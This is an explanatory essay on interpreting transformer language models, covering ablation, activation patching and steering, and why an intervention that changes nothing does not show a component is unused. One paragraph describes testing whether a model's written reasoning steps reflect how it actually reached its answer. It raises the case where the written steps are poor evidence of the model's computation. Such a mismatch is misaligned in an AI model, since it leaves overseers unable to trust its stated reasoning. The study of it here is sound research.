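# When Insensitivity to Intervention Means a Model Component Is Causally Idle

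## How researchers intervene on parts of a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Training sets the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, and nobody specifies what each one is for. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's inner computations, aimed at translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Much of the field's evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes or removes one internal part, runs the network again and looks at the output.

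Intervening on a part of a language model often has no detectable effect on the output. This null result can mean that the network was not using the part. It can also occur because another part compensates for the missing one, because the network corrects the disturbance at a later stage, or because the experiment could not have shown an effect. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the parts are and exactly what researchers do to them.

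### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model keeps a running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view and describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and, at any depth, is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream's width ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take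 a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide.

Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information from one position to another. For a given position *i*, it assigns a weight to each position up to and including *i*, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, transforms it with a learned matrix *W*, and adds the result to the stream at *i*:

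output at *i* = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ W, over positions *j* ≤ *i*

Here *xⱼ* is the stream at position *j* and *aᵢⱼ* is the weight on it. Later positions are out of reach, so only the last position has access to the whole text. The other kind of component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. A typical layer contains several heads, which run in parallel, followed by one MLP:

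new stream = old stream + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The logits at the last position give the model's prediction for the next token.

The final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term from each head and each MLP. (Transformers also rescale the stream just before the unembedding, so the sum is no longer exact. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, avoid this problem by holding the scale at its value from the ordinary run.) A component's own term is only part of its influence, though, because later components read its output and may change their own output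 as a result.

### Setting a value by hand

A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to logits. Each number in it is computed only from earlier ones, so a forward pass has the form of a causal model, a graph whose arrows show which quantities determine which others. An intervention cuts a component off from its inputs and sets it to a value the researcher chooses, written do(component := value) in the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Everything upstream of the component stays the same, and the model recomputes everything downstream. If f(x) is the model's output on text x, the intervention's effect is the difference between f(x) and f(x | do(component := value)).

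Researchers know a language model's causal graph completely, whereas in most sciences the graph is in doubt. As McGrath and colleagues point out, they can also read every variable at once and chain together as many interventions as needed. The difficulty is that there are an enormous number of variables, and none are labeled with their meaning. Researchers can also repeat the computation with and without the intervention, as *Represented but misread* (2026) notes of its own experiments. So when the text and settings are the same, any difference between two runs comes from the intervention. Finding no difference is equally reliable evidence that the intervention changed nothing between those two runs, but it is much less clear what this shows about the component.

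### Four interventions

Ablation replaces a component's value with one meant to carry no information about the current input. The crudest version sets the value to zero, while a common alternative uses the component's average value over many texts. The choice of replacement can affect the result. The component need not be a head or an MLP. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) ablates a single direction in the residual stream, along which the model's state varies with the language of the text. It projects out that direction and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged.

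Activation patching replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces the same MLP's output with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Both prompts are in English, have the same grammar and concern a location, so the patch mainly tests for information about the landmark. A patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would test for the language of the prompt instead. Researchers patch from an intact prompt into a corrupted one to see whether this restores the right answer, and in the other direction to see whether it breaks it.

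When a patch works, the effect can be very large. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. They took the output of its first MLP on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and put it into a run on a recording of rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification flipped. (They list this as one more type of ablation, "interchange ablation". Terminology in the field is loose, and it is clearer to keep patching and ablation apart.)

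Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation, the value a component or the stream has at some point in a run, in order to push the output in a given direction. The usual way to get such a vector, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes it, is to record the model's activations under two contrasting conditions and take the difference. In *Steering the Language Axis* the vector points from one language towards another, and the formula is

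h′ = h + α · Δ · d

where h is the stream at some layer, d the language direction, Δ the average distance between the two languages along it, and α a strength that the experimenters vary from 0 to 30. Steering leaves the original value in place underneath. A null result from steering therefore differs in kind from a null result from ablation, since nobody has taken anything away.

Adding noise is the crudest of the four methods. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard version. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", researchers add random numbers to the vectors of the tokens that name the landmark. The noise is large, about three times the normal spread of token vectors, and usually stops the model from answering "Paris". Researchers then restore components one at a time to see which of them bring the answer back.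 Heimersheim and Nanda report that with only slightly less noise, the model can still complete the prompt correctly.

### What counts as a change

The same output can look changed or unchanged depending on the measure, and the usual measures can differ widely on a much-studied task called indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually study the task in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

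Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token comes out on top. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts it at 79.7% for this model. Probability is the share of the model's prediction that goes to "Mary", and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found an average of 49%. The logit difference is

logit(Mary) − logit(John)

and its average in their experiments was 3.56, with "Mary" ahead of "John" on 99.3% of prompts. These figures are compatible. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.56), and a good part of the remaining probability goes to words that are neither name.

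Suppose an ablation cuts the logit difference between "Mary" and another name from 3.5 to 1.5. If "Mary" is still the top token, accuracy does not change. Probability does change, but according to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They trust the logit difference most, because components add to logits and the measure reflects partial effects. But a head that raises the logits of both names equally does not change the difference, even if the model depends on that head to produce a name at all.

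### One head on one prompt

Head 9.9 is one of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Numbering starts from zero, so it is the tenth head of the tenth layer. Wang and colleagues class it, along with heads 9.6 and 10.0, as a name mover head. At the last word of the prompt, "to", these heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the name that should come next, and they write that name into the residual stream. To test the copying, the researchers fed names through each head and checked whether the same name was among the five tokens ranked highest by the head's output. The name was there more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

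The researcher first runs the model on the Mary-and-John prompt without intervening and records the two logits. The altered run uses the same prompt with do(head 9.9 at "to" := average output). Wang and colleagues computed the average over sentences built on the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The average preserves what these sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next, but not which name it is. Layers 0 to 8 and the other eleven heads of layer 9 compute exactly what they did in the clean run, because they run before or alongside head 9.9 and don't read its output. The MLP of layer 9 and all of layers 10 and 11 then work on a stream that lacks the head's usual contribution.

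Researchers then compare the two runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clean run gives logits of 15.0 for "Mary" and 11.5 for "John", and the altered run gives 14.8 and 11.3. Both logits have dropped by 0.2, so the logit difference is 3.5 in each run, and by this measure the experiment has produced a null result.

Wang and colleagues had identified three name mover heads, including head 9.9, as writing the answer. When they ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. It would have been wrong to conclude that the heads were unused, because other heads had taken over their function.

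Introductory texts tend to infer, without much qualification, that a component is idle if intervening on it leaves the output unchanged. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) says that if removing an input token does not change the prediction, "we conclude that the i-th token has no influence". Lincroft and colleagues say that if patching leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". This conclusion is weaker, since a component without that information may still have other functions, but it does not account for information stored in two places at once. McGrath and colleagues, by contrast, warn against taking a weak ablation effect to mean that a component is unimportant.

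### Why the answer matters

Engineers prune a model by deleting parts that seem to do nothing, which makes it smaller and cheaper to run. They can often delete many parts. Ferrando and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which models lost a significant fraction of their attention heads without performing worse. But parts that can be removed individually without harm may not be safe to remove together. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did well on the Mary-and-John task unless the missing MLP was the first. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

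Anyone explaining a model's computation risks leaving out parts the model really uses. Such errors also matter in practice, because people act on these explanations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) surveys these applications and groups them by whether they improve a model's alignment, capability or efficiency. An engineer who tries to suppress a harmful behaviour but has overlooked half of the components behind it may suppress very little of it.

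Researchers can also intervene on text that the model writes itself. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people who oversee these models read the steps to learn how the model reached its conclusion. A researcher can change one of these steps, for example from "7 × 8 = 56" to "7 × 8 = 54", and let the model continue from there. If the final answer is still right, the model may have reached it without using the written line, which would make the line poor evidence of how the model got there. The model may instead have processed the line and corrected the error, in which case it was using the written steps, as overseers hope.

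## What "causally idle" means, and the argument from no change to no use

A model component can take part in a computation that would have reached the same result without it. An engineer deciding whether to delete the component only needs to know whether the model will behave the same without it, but a researcher explaining the computation needs to know whether the component took part. "Idle" therefore needs a definition before anyone can argue that a null result shows a component is idle.

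### Three strengths of idleness

Call the component A. The weakest claim covers a single edit to A on an input x, in an otherwise intact model:

f(x | do(A := a₀)) = f(x), for the one replacement value a₀ that the researcher used

A is then *idle under one edit*, which is only another way of stating the null result. A stronger claim covers every value that A might take:

f(x | do(A := a)) = f(x), for every permitted value a

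A is then *idle alone*, since the rest of the model is unchanged. The permitted values are usually those that A takes on some real text. Without this limit the claim would nearly always be false, because setting A to a million would wreck the output through almost any later component that reads A.

The strongest claim also allows changes elsewhere:

f(x | do(A := a, W := w)) = f(x | do(W := w)), for every permitted a, every set W of other components and every permitted setting w

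Component A is *causally idle* on input x if any two altered models that differ only in A always give the same output on x. In that case, no change to the rest of the model can make A affect that output.

Nobody can check the strongest claim in a whole model by testing every combination of components. Switching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads on or off gives 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, about 2 × 10⁴³, for a single prompt. Testing every combination is feasible for small groups. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons it studied in four small language models. For anything much larger, researchers have to sample combinations or search for damaging ones. Parameter decomposition methods, which split a model's weights into pieces, do this as part of their training.

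### Causal importance in parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define the causal importance of a piece of a network by how far one can ablate it without changing the output. Their pieces are parts of weight matrices, so they need not line up with heads or neurons. The method approximates each matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, each of which reads one direction v of the incoming activation and writes one direction u:

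W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

On each input, every piece gets an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) · r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1

A piece with g = 1 has a mask of 1 and stays intact. With g = 0 the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the piece may be removed, kept whole, or shrunk to any size in between. With g = 0.3 the piece can shrink to 30% of its size but no further. The importances are right if the output stays approximately the same for every combination of r values across all the pieces. A small auxiliary network predicts the values of g, and a penalty pushes them towards zero, so a piece should keep a high value only if the output would otherwise change too much.

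*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to require that every combination of ablations leave the output intact, instead of only testing what happens when all the unimportant pieces are deleted together. One is that pieces can cancel out. If two pieces push the output equally hard in opposite directions, deleting either one alone changes the output but deleting both does not, so a researcher who only deleted them together would conclude that both were unused.

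The other reason is that a spurious decomposition can pass the easier test perfectly. For each training text, someone could invent a piece that reproduces the model's output on that text by itself, and label it important on that text only. Deleting all the other pieces would then give the right output on every training text. But these pieces amount to a lookup table, which one could build without looking inside the model. The decomposition fails when some of the supposedly irrelevant pieces stay in place, because they interfere with the piece that is meant to produce the output.

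There are infinitely many combinations of partial ablations, so the 2025 method samples masks at random. The 2026 method adds an adversary, which searches for the masks that do the most damage without ablating the important pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random masks raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The adversary did far more damage, which they measured by KL divergence, or how much two probability distributions differ (zero if they are identical). The divergence reached 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320.

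So components that look dispensable under random testing can still matter when an adversary chooses the tests. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they doubt that complete robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random interference from circuitry that the model is not really using. They suggest focusing on the combinations of edits that someone might realistically want to make. The same advice applies to causal idleness. Few components in a trained network are likely to be causally idle in the literal sense, so a usable claim of idleness must specify the edits and combinations it covers.

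### Six small circuits

Null results can arise in quite different ways, which the simple arithmetic circuits below illustrate. In each one, a researcher edits A and the output y does not change.

**A is unread.** Let A = 1, B = 3 and y = B. Changing A never changes y, whatever the value of B. In a transformer, this happens when a component writes to the residual stream in a direction that no later component reads. Bushnaq and colleagues point out the reverse case, in which weights read only directions where the current input has no activation. Those weights output zero and have no effect downstream.

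Let y = max(A, B), where A and B can each be 0 or 1, and suppose both are 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1 because the other is still 1. Setting both to 0 changes y to 0.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a version of this circuit in which A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1. The circuit's ordinary behaviour fits three explanations equally well, in which y depends only on A, only on B, or on both. Preferring the smallest explanation does not help, because A and B are interchangeable. Intervening on the unit that an explanation leaves out settles the question. When both units are 0, setting A to 1 raises y to 1, which contradicts an explanation that mentions only B.

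**A has a backup.** Here y is still max(A, B), but B switches on only when A is 0. In the ordinary run, A = 1 and B = 0. Setting A to 0 turns B on, so y stays at 1. To reveal A's effect, the researcher sets A to 0 while holding B at its ordinary value of 0, which gives y = 0. In the previous circuit, holding B at its ordinary value would have left y at 1 because B was already on. A partial ablation can also reveal A's effect if A can take values between 0 and 1. At A = 0.5, B stays off and y falls to 0.5.

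**A is cancelled.** Let A = 2, C = −A and y = 5 + A + C. Any change in A changes C by the opposite amount, so y is 5 for every value of A. If the researcher holds C at −2 and sets A to 0, y drops to 3.

**A exceeds a threshold.** Let A = 10, with y = 1 if A is above 3 and y = 0 otherwise. Changing A to 7 or 20 leaves y at 1, but reducing it to 2 changes y to 0.

**A fills a position.** Suppose an attention head spreads its weight equally over all the positions it can attend to, and there are two, A's and B's. It extracts the number 4 from B's position and 0 from A's, because its matrix maps every permitted vector there to 0. The output is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, and replacing A's vector with any other permitted vector doesn't change it. Deleting A's position puts all the weight on B's, and the output becomes 4.

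| Circuit | Edit that changes nothing | Second edit that exposes A | How idle A is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread | A := 0, y stays 3 | None | Causally idle |
| Either will do | A := 0, y stays 1 | A := 0 and B := 0, y = 0 | Idle alone |
| Backup | A := 0, y stays 1 | A := 0 with B held at 0, y = 0 | Idle alone, if A is only ever on or off |
| Cancelled | A := 0, y stays 5 | A := 0 with C held at −2, y = 3 | Idle alone |
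| Threshold | A := 7, y stays 1 | A := 2, y = 0 | Idle under one edit |
| Filled position | Another vector at A, y stays 2 | Delete the position, y = 4 | Content causally idle, position in use |

Studying A alone more thoroughly would reveal the threshold, but no number of tested values of A would reveal the on/off backup or the cancellation on these inputs.

In the circuit where either unit is enough, parameter decomposition should label one unit important and the other unimportant, although neither is causally idle. If A is labelled important and B unimportant, every allowed ablation leaves A in place, so y stays at 1. The opposite labelling works just as well. Labelling both unimportant fails, and labelling both important adds an unnecessary penalty. "Unimportant" here means dispensable as long as the important pieces stay.

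### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers of causation have debated two of these circuits for decades, usually through examples about fires and rocks. The debate arose from a theory that is close to the reasoning behind ablation. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. C causes E if a chain of such dependences links them. Ablating a component and looking at the output tests the second condition. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has adopted this theory and often ignored its known problems.

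One of these is overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, where either match alone would burn the whole forest down. If one match is removed, the other still burns the forest down, so on Lewis's test the fire depends on neither, even though the matches caused it. The circuit y = max(A, B) has the same structure.

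The other is pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect before another can. In Ned Hall's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead. Suzy's throw plainly caused the shattering, yet the shattering does not depend on it. Lewis hoped that chains of dependence would handle such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, doubts about pre-emption later led him to revise the theory fairly radically.

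Halpern and Pearl keep the idea of dependence but allow it to show up under a contingency, meaning some change to the other variables. In simplified form, X having the value x caused an outcome if these conditions hold:

- X did have the value x, and the outcome did occur.
- Under some contingency, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
- With X left at x, the outcome still occurs under that contingency, even if one applies only part of it or puts variables on the path from X to the outcome back to their actual values.
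- No smaller part of the proposed cause would do.

For the first arsonist, the contingency is that the second match stays unlit. The fire then depends on the first match, which still burns the forest down, so the first match is a cause. By symmetry, so is the second. For Suzy, the contingency is that Billy doesn't throw, and by the same reasoning her throw is a cause. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, so if we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause, because it fails the third condition.

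Experimenters can use the same two kinds of contingency. They can ablate B along with A, which sets B to a value it did not have, like leaving the second match unlit. Or they can hold a backup at its ordinary value while ablating A. Halpern and Pearl note that a contingency that only freezes variables at their actual values automatically satisfies the third condition, so the second method is safer. But it cannot expose overdetermination, because freezing the second match at its actual value leaves it lit.

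Their definition also separates two possible meanings of "unused". The backup in the third circuit, like Billy, did not cause the output in the ordinary run. But it is not causally idle, because it determines the output once A is gone. A researcher explaining how the model got this particular answer can leave the backup out, but an engineer about to delete A should take it into account.

Mueller's contribution is to apply this to neural networks, where the quantities are continuous and the problem is easy to miss. Suppose two neurons each add 4 to the input z of a third unit, whose activation follows the saturating logistic curve 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With both neurons active, the activation is 0.9997. Removing one reduces it to 0.98, a drop that many researchers would treat as no effect. Removing both reduces it to 0.5.

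Mueller classes the backup heads of GPT-2 small as pre-emption, and considers this an easier problem than overdetermination. Once researchers have found the main component, they can ablate it and see which other components start to matter. Overdetermination has no such starting point, because ablating any one component alone has no visible effect. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push the output in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable share.

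*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model whose MLP units compute logical operations. Ablating a single unit that distinguishes grammatical words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information. Ablating a whole block of units changed the predictions by more than the sum of their separate effects. The paper concludes that training spreads a feature over many units, and that researchers should remove the feature's direction from all of them at once.

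Yavuz found something similar in a different kind of experiment. The models had to answer questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is often made the models answer "Simba" instead. In 17 of the 28 cases where the patch reversed the model's preference, the group contained two sets of neurons with no member in common, each of which was enough to do it. Leave any one neuron out of the patch, and at least one of those sets is still complete. A researcher who tested the neurons by leaving them out one at a time might well conclude that none of them mattered. (This concerns what it takes to change an answer, so it is only indirect evidence about how the models reach "Scar" in the first place.)

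Mueller recommends ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is inactive. If either intervention has an effect, the component counts as causally relevant. This works on y = max(A, B), as the intervention on the other input showed. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs cases in which several components carry the same information, and patching any one of them produces the effect but ablating any one of them does not remove it. The paper also points out that a patch can change a model's behaviour through a direction the model does not ordinarily use, so patching can overstate a component's role just as ablation can understate it.

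Mueller objects to accepting a few missed redundant components in exchange for a tractable method, because the omissions need not be random. If models encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, ablating one component at a time will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

### Is the cancelled component idle?

The cancelled A is the hardest of the six to classify. One reason to call it idle is that y is 5 whatever A does. An engineer could delete A without changing the output, as long as C kept reading the empty slot.

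But C reads A, and C's only work in this circuit is to remove what A adds. Ablate C and y jumps to 7. Anyone who has already crossed A off the list has no way to explain the 7. Causal importance gives a strange verdict here too: A comes out as unimportant and C as important, so the one piece that the model supposedly needs is there to counteract a piece that it does not need. (In the cancellation that Bushnaq and colleagues describe, neither piece reads the other, so ablating either one changes the output and both count as important.)

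A well-known puzzle about causation, also from Hall, is similar. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been fine without it. Mueller uses the story to show that dependence does not pass reliably along a causal chain, and expects such failures to be the norm in neural networks, where many other neurons feed into every intermediate unit.

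Halpern and Pearl's definition nevertheless treats the two cases differently. If the hiker still ducks but the boulder is removed, the hiker survives, so the boulder did not cause the survival. If C is held at −2 and A is removed, y falls to 3, so A = 2 is a cause of y = 5. The verdicts differ because ducking does the hiker no harm when there is no boulder, whereas C's −2 lowers y when A is not there to cancel it.

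By the definition used here, the cancelled A is idle alone but not causally idle. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a small language model that continues numbered lists. Earlier work had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next number, but no features that appeared to feed into it, because the analysis had kept only features with a large enough effect on the model's output. Mueller instead set out to explain the activation of the layer-3 feature, and found features that detect individual numbers, followed by features for sequences of numbers and for increasing sequences. The earlier analysis had left these out, although they are needed to explain where the layer-3 feature comes from.

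### From no change to no use

With these cases in hand it is possible to write the argument out. A researcher edits A on some inputs and the measured output does not change. To conclude that the model does not use A for the task, the researcher needs six further premises:

1. The edit changed what A carries.
2. The experiment could have registered an effect.
3. Nothing else replaced or offset the loss.
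4. The inputs include some on which the model would use A, if it uses A at all.
5. Nothing corrected the disturbance on the way to the output.
6. The edit came before later components had read A's content.

If any of these is false, the experiment has not settled whether A is used, because the null result could occur even if A is used.

The argument assumes that the edit changed something, which needs checking. Yavuz found a case where this was close to false. Twelve neurons in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, seemed to matter when it answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had no effect. Yet replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons carried nearly the same values on every question, typically deviating from their averages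 by 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53, so the replacement barely changed them. The replacement result alone would justify concluding that the neurons carry no information about which country the question concerns, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use them.

The same study illustrates the premise about registering an effect. Yavuz had to rerun the capital-city experiment at higher numerical precision because the usual 16-bit format was too coarse to measure the effects of single neurons. The other experiments stayed in that format. In those, changing how the computer batched the calculation could shift the results by 0.125 to 0.5 logits, so an effect smaller than that shift would have been indistinguishable from no effect.

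The premise that nothing replaced or offset the loss rules out three of the six circuits: the one where either unit is enough, the one with a backup, and the one with cancellation. It is also the hardest premise to establish, because it concerns components that the researcher may not have identified. It is false for the three name mover heads of GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating these heads together with their backups cut the model's margin 4.6 times as much as ablating the three heads alone.

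The choice of inputs matters because networks use most of their parts only some of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter model into pieces, about 10,000 of which were active somewhere in the data. On average, only 205 of these, or about 2%, had any causal importance at a given token position. If a piece matters at 2% of positions, a researcher who tests it at 50 randomly chosen positions has roughly a 35% chance of missing all the positions where it matters.

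Correction on the way to the output still relies on A, whereas a backup supplies what A no longer does. In the threshold circuit, nothing new switches on, and the output survives because enough of A's contribution remains. Correction is therefore a poor reason to call A idle.

An intervention can fail to change the answer because it comes too late, even if the model used the information it removes. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies the country from a landmark's token to the last position. If a researcher overwrites the landmark's vector in layer 5, the answer stays the same because the country has already been copied. The same edit in layer 2 would have changed the answer. Tests of written reasoning can have the same problem if a researcher alters a line after the model has already repeated its result further down.

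Even a null result that satisfies all six premises concerns only the values that the researcher put into A. The head that averages over two positions satisfies all six, because the replacement vectors differ, the measurement is exact, and nothing compensates. The researcher can correctly conclude that the model does not use the content at A, but deleting the position to save computation would still double the output.

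## Total, direct and indirect effects

A null result means that an intervention's effects on the output add up to roughly zero, although the separate effects may be large. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) discusses a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy can also cause clots, so the pill reduces clots by preventing pregnancies. If the two effects were equally large, women on the pill would have as many clots as other women, even though the pill was causing some of their clots.

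Causal mediation analysis separates effects that take different routes. It involves a treatment X, an outcome Y and a mediator Z, which X affects and which in turn affects Y. Here X is the pill, Z is pregnancy and Y is clots. Pearl compares a reference value of the treatment, x* (no pill), with a new value, x (the pill). Write Z(x) for the value the mediator takes under x, and Y(x, z) for the outcome when the treatment is x and someone sets the mediator to z. Then:

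total effect = Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural direct effect = Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

natural indirect effect = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))

For the total effect, a woman takes the pill and everything else responds as it normally would. For the direct effect, she takes the pill, but her chance of pregnancy stays what it would have been without it. For the indirect effect, she doesn't take the pill, but her chance of pregnancy is what it would have been if she had.

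In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a nonlinear system they may not, as another of Pearl's examples shows. A patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The total effect of the drug is recovery. Its natural direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing without the drug, the natural indirect effect is zero too. The recovery comes entirely from the combination, which is not included in either the direct or the indirect effect.

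### The first use on language models

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this method to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Their treatment was a change to the prompt, and their mediator was a neuron or an attention head.

In Vig and colleagues' worked example, the model is given the prompt "The nurse said that" and assigns a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes, so the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes with "man". To find the direct effect, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its value for "nurse".

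In GPT-2 small, single neurons seemed to have very little effect. Their separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Part of this gap may come from how the effect is measured. If ten neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1 and the sum is 10, but together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023. For attention heads, which Vig and colleagues tested on other prompts, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. This surprised the researchers because the model is highly nonlinear, and they noted that it requires the prompt and the mediator not to interact.

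### A component's own effects

Vig and colleagues wanted to know how a change in the prompt reaches the output. A researcher may instead want to know what component A does to the output on a fixed prompt. For this purpose McGrath and colleagues treat A as the treatment and the other components as mediators. With f(x) for the output on prompt x, as before:

total effect of A = f(x | do(A := a₀)) − f(x)

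direct effect of A = f(x | do(A := a₀, every other component := its value on x)) − f(x)

Ablation measures A's total effect. The logits are a sum with one term per component, so A's direct effect is the change in its own term when the rescaling of the stream stays fixed. The direct effect is easier to calculate because researchers don't have to run the model again.

"Direct" therefore has two meanings. The prompt's direct effect bypasses A, whereas A's direct effect goes from A to the logits without passing through anything else. If a researcher runs the model on a clean prompt but replaces A's value with its value on a corrupted prompt, the change in output is both A's total effect and one measure of the prompt's indirect effect through A.

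A's total effect can be zero even when its direct effect is not. This happens in the cancelled and backup circuits described earlier, which correspond to what McGrath and colleagues call erasure and self-repair. Setting A to 0 leaves the output of both circuits unchanged. If the researcher also holds the later component at its original value, the output falls, and that fall is A's direct effect.

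In the seven-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the direct effect was larger than the effect of ablation for most prompts and layers, because later layers compensated for part of what ablation removed. The researchers had expected the opposite, since ablation removes a layer's own term and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

A zero direct effect is no better evidence that a component is unused. Early layers in the same model had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work through later layers. A component at an earlier position in the text cannot directly affect the prediction, since its information has to pass through an attention head to reach the last position.

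Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda recommend for following up on a first search, passes the replaced value to only one chosen later component. Unlike ordinary patching, it can distinguish a component that affects the output only through a later one from a component that writes directly to the output while the later one amplifies or dampens its signal.

A component's total and direct effects can both be zero even though the model uses it. Suppose that components A and B feed C, that only C writes to the output, and that C needs just one of its two inputs. A has no direct effect because it reaches the output only through C, and it has no total effect because B alone is enough for C.

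### The direction of the patch

Patching in the opposite direction reveals A's effect in this circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda call putting a corrupted value into a clean run *noising*, and putting a clean value into a corrupted run *denoising*. Neither has to involve random numbers. Noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In the table, 1 is the value on the clean prompt and 0 is the value on the corrupted one.

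| Run | C = A or B | C = A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A noised (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 |

Noising misses both inputs of the OR circuit, just as ablating one at a time does, but denoising finds both. In the AND circuit, noising finds both, while denoising A changes nothing because B is still corrupted.

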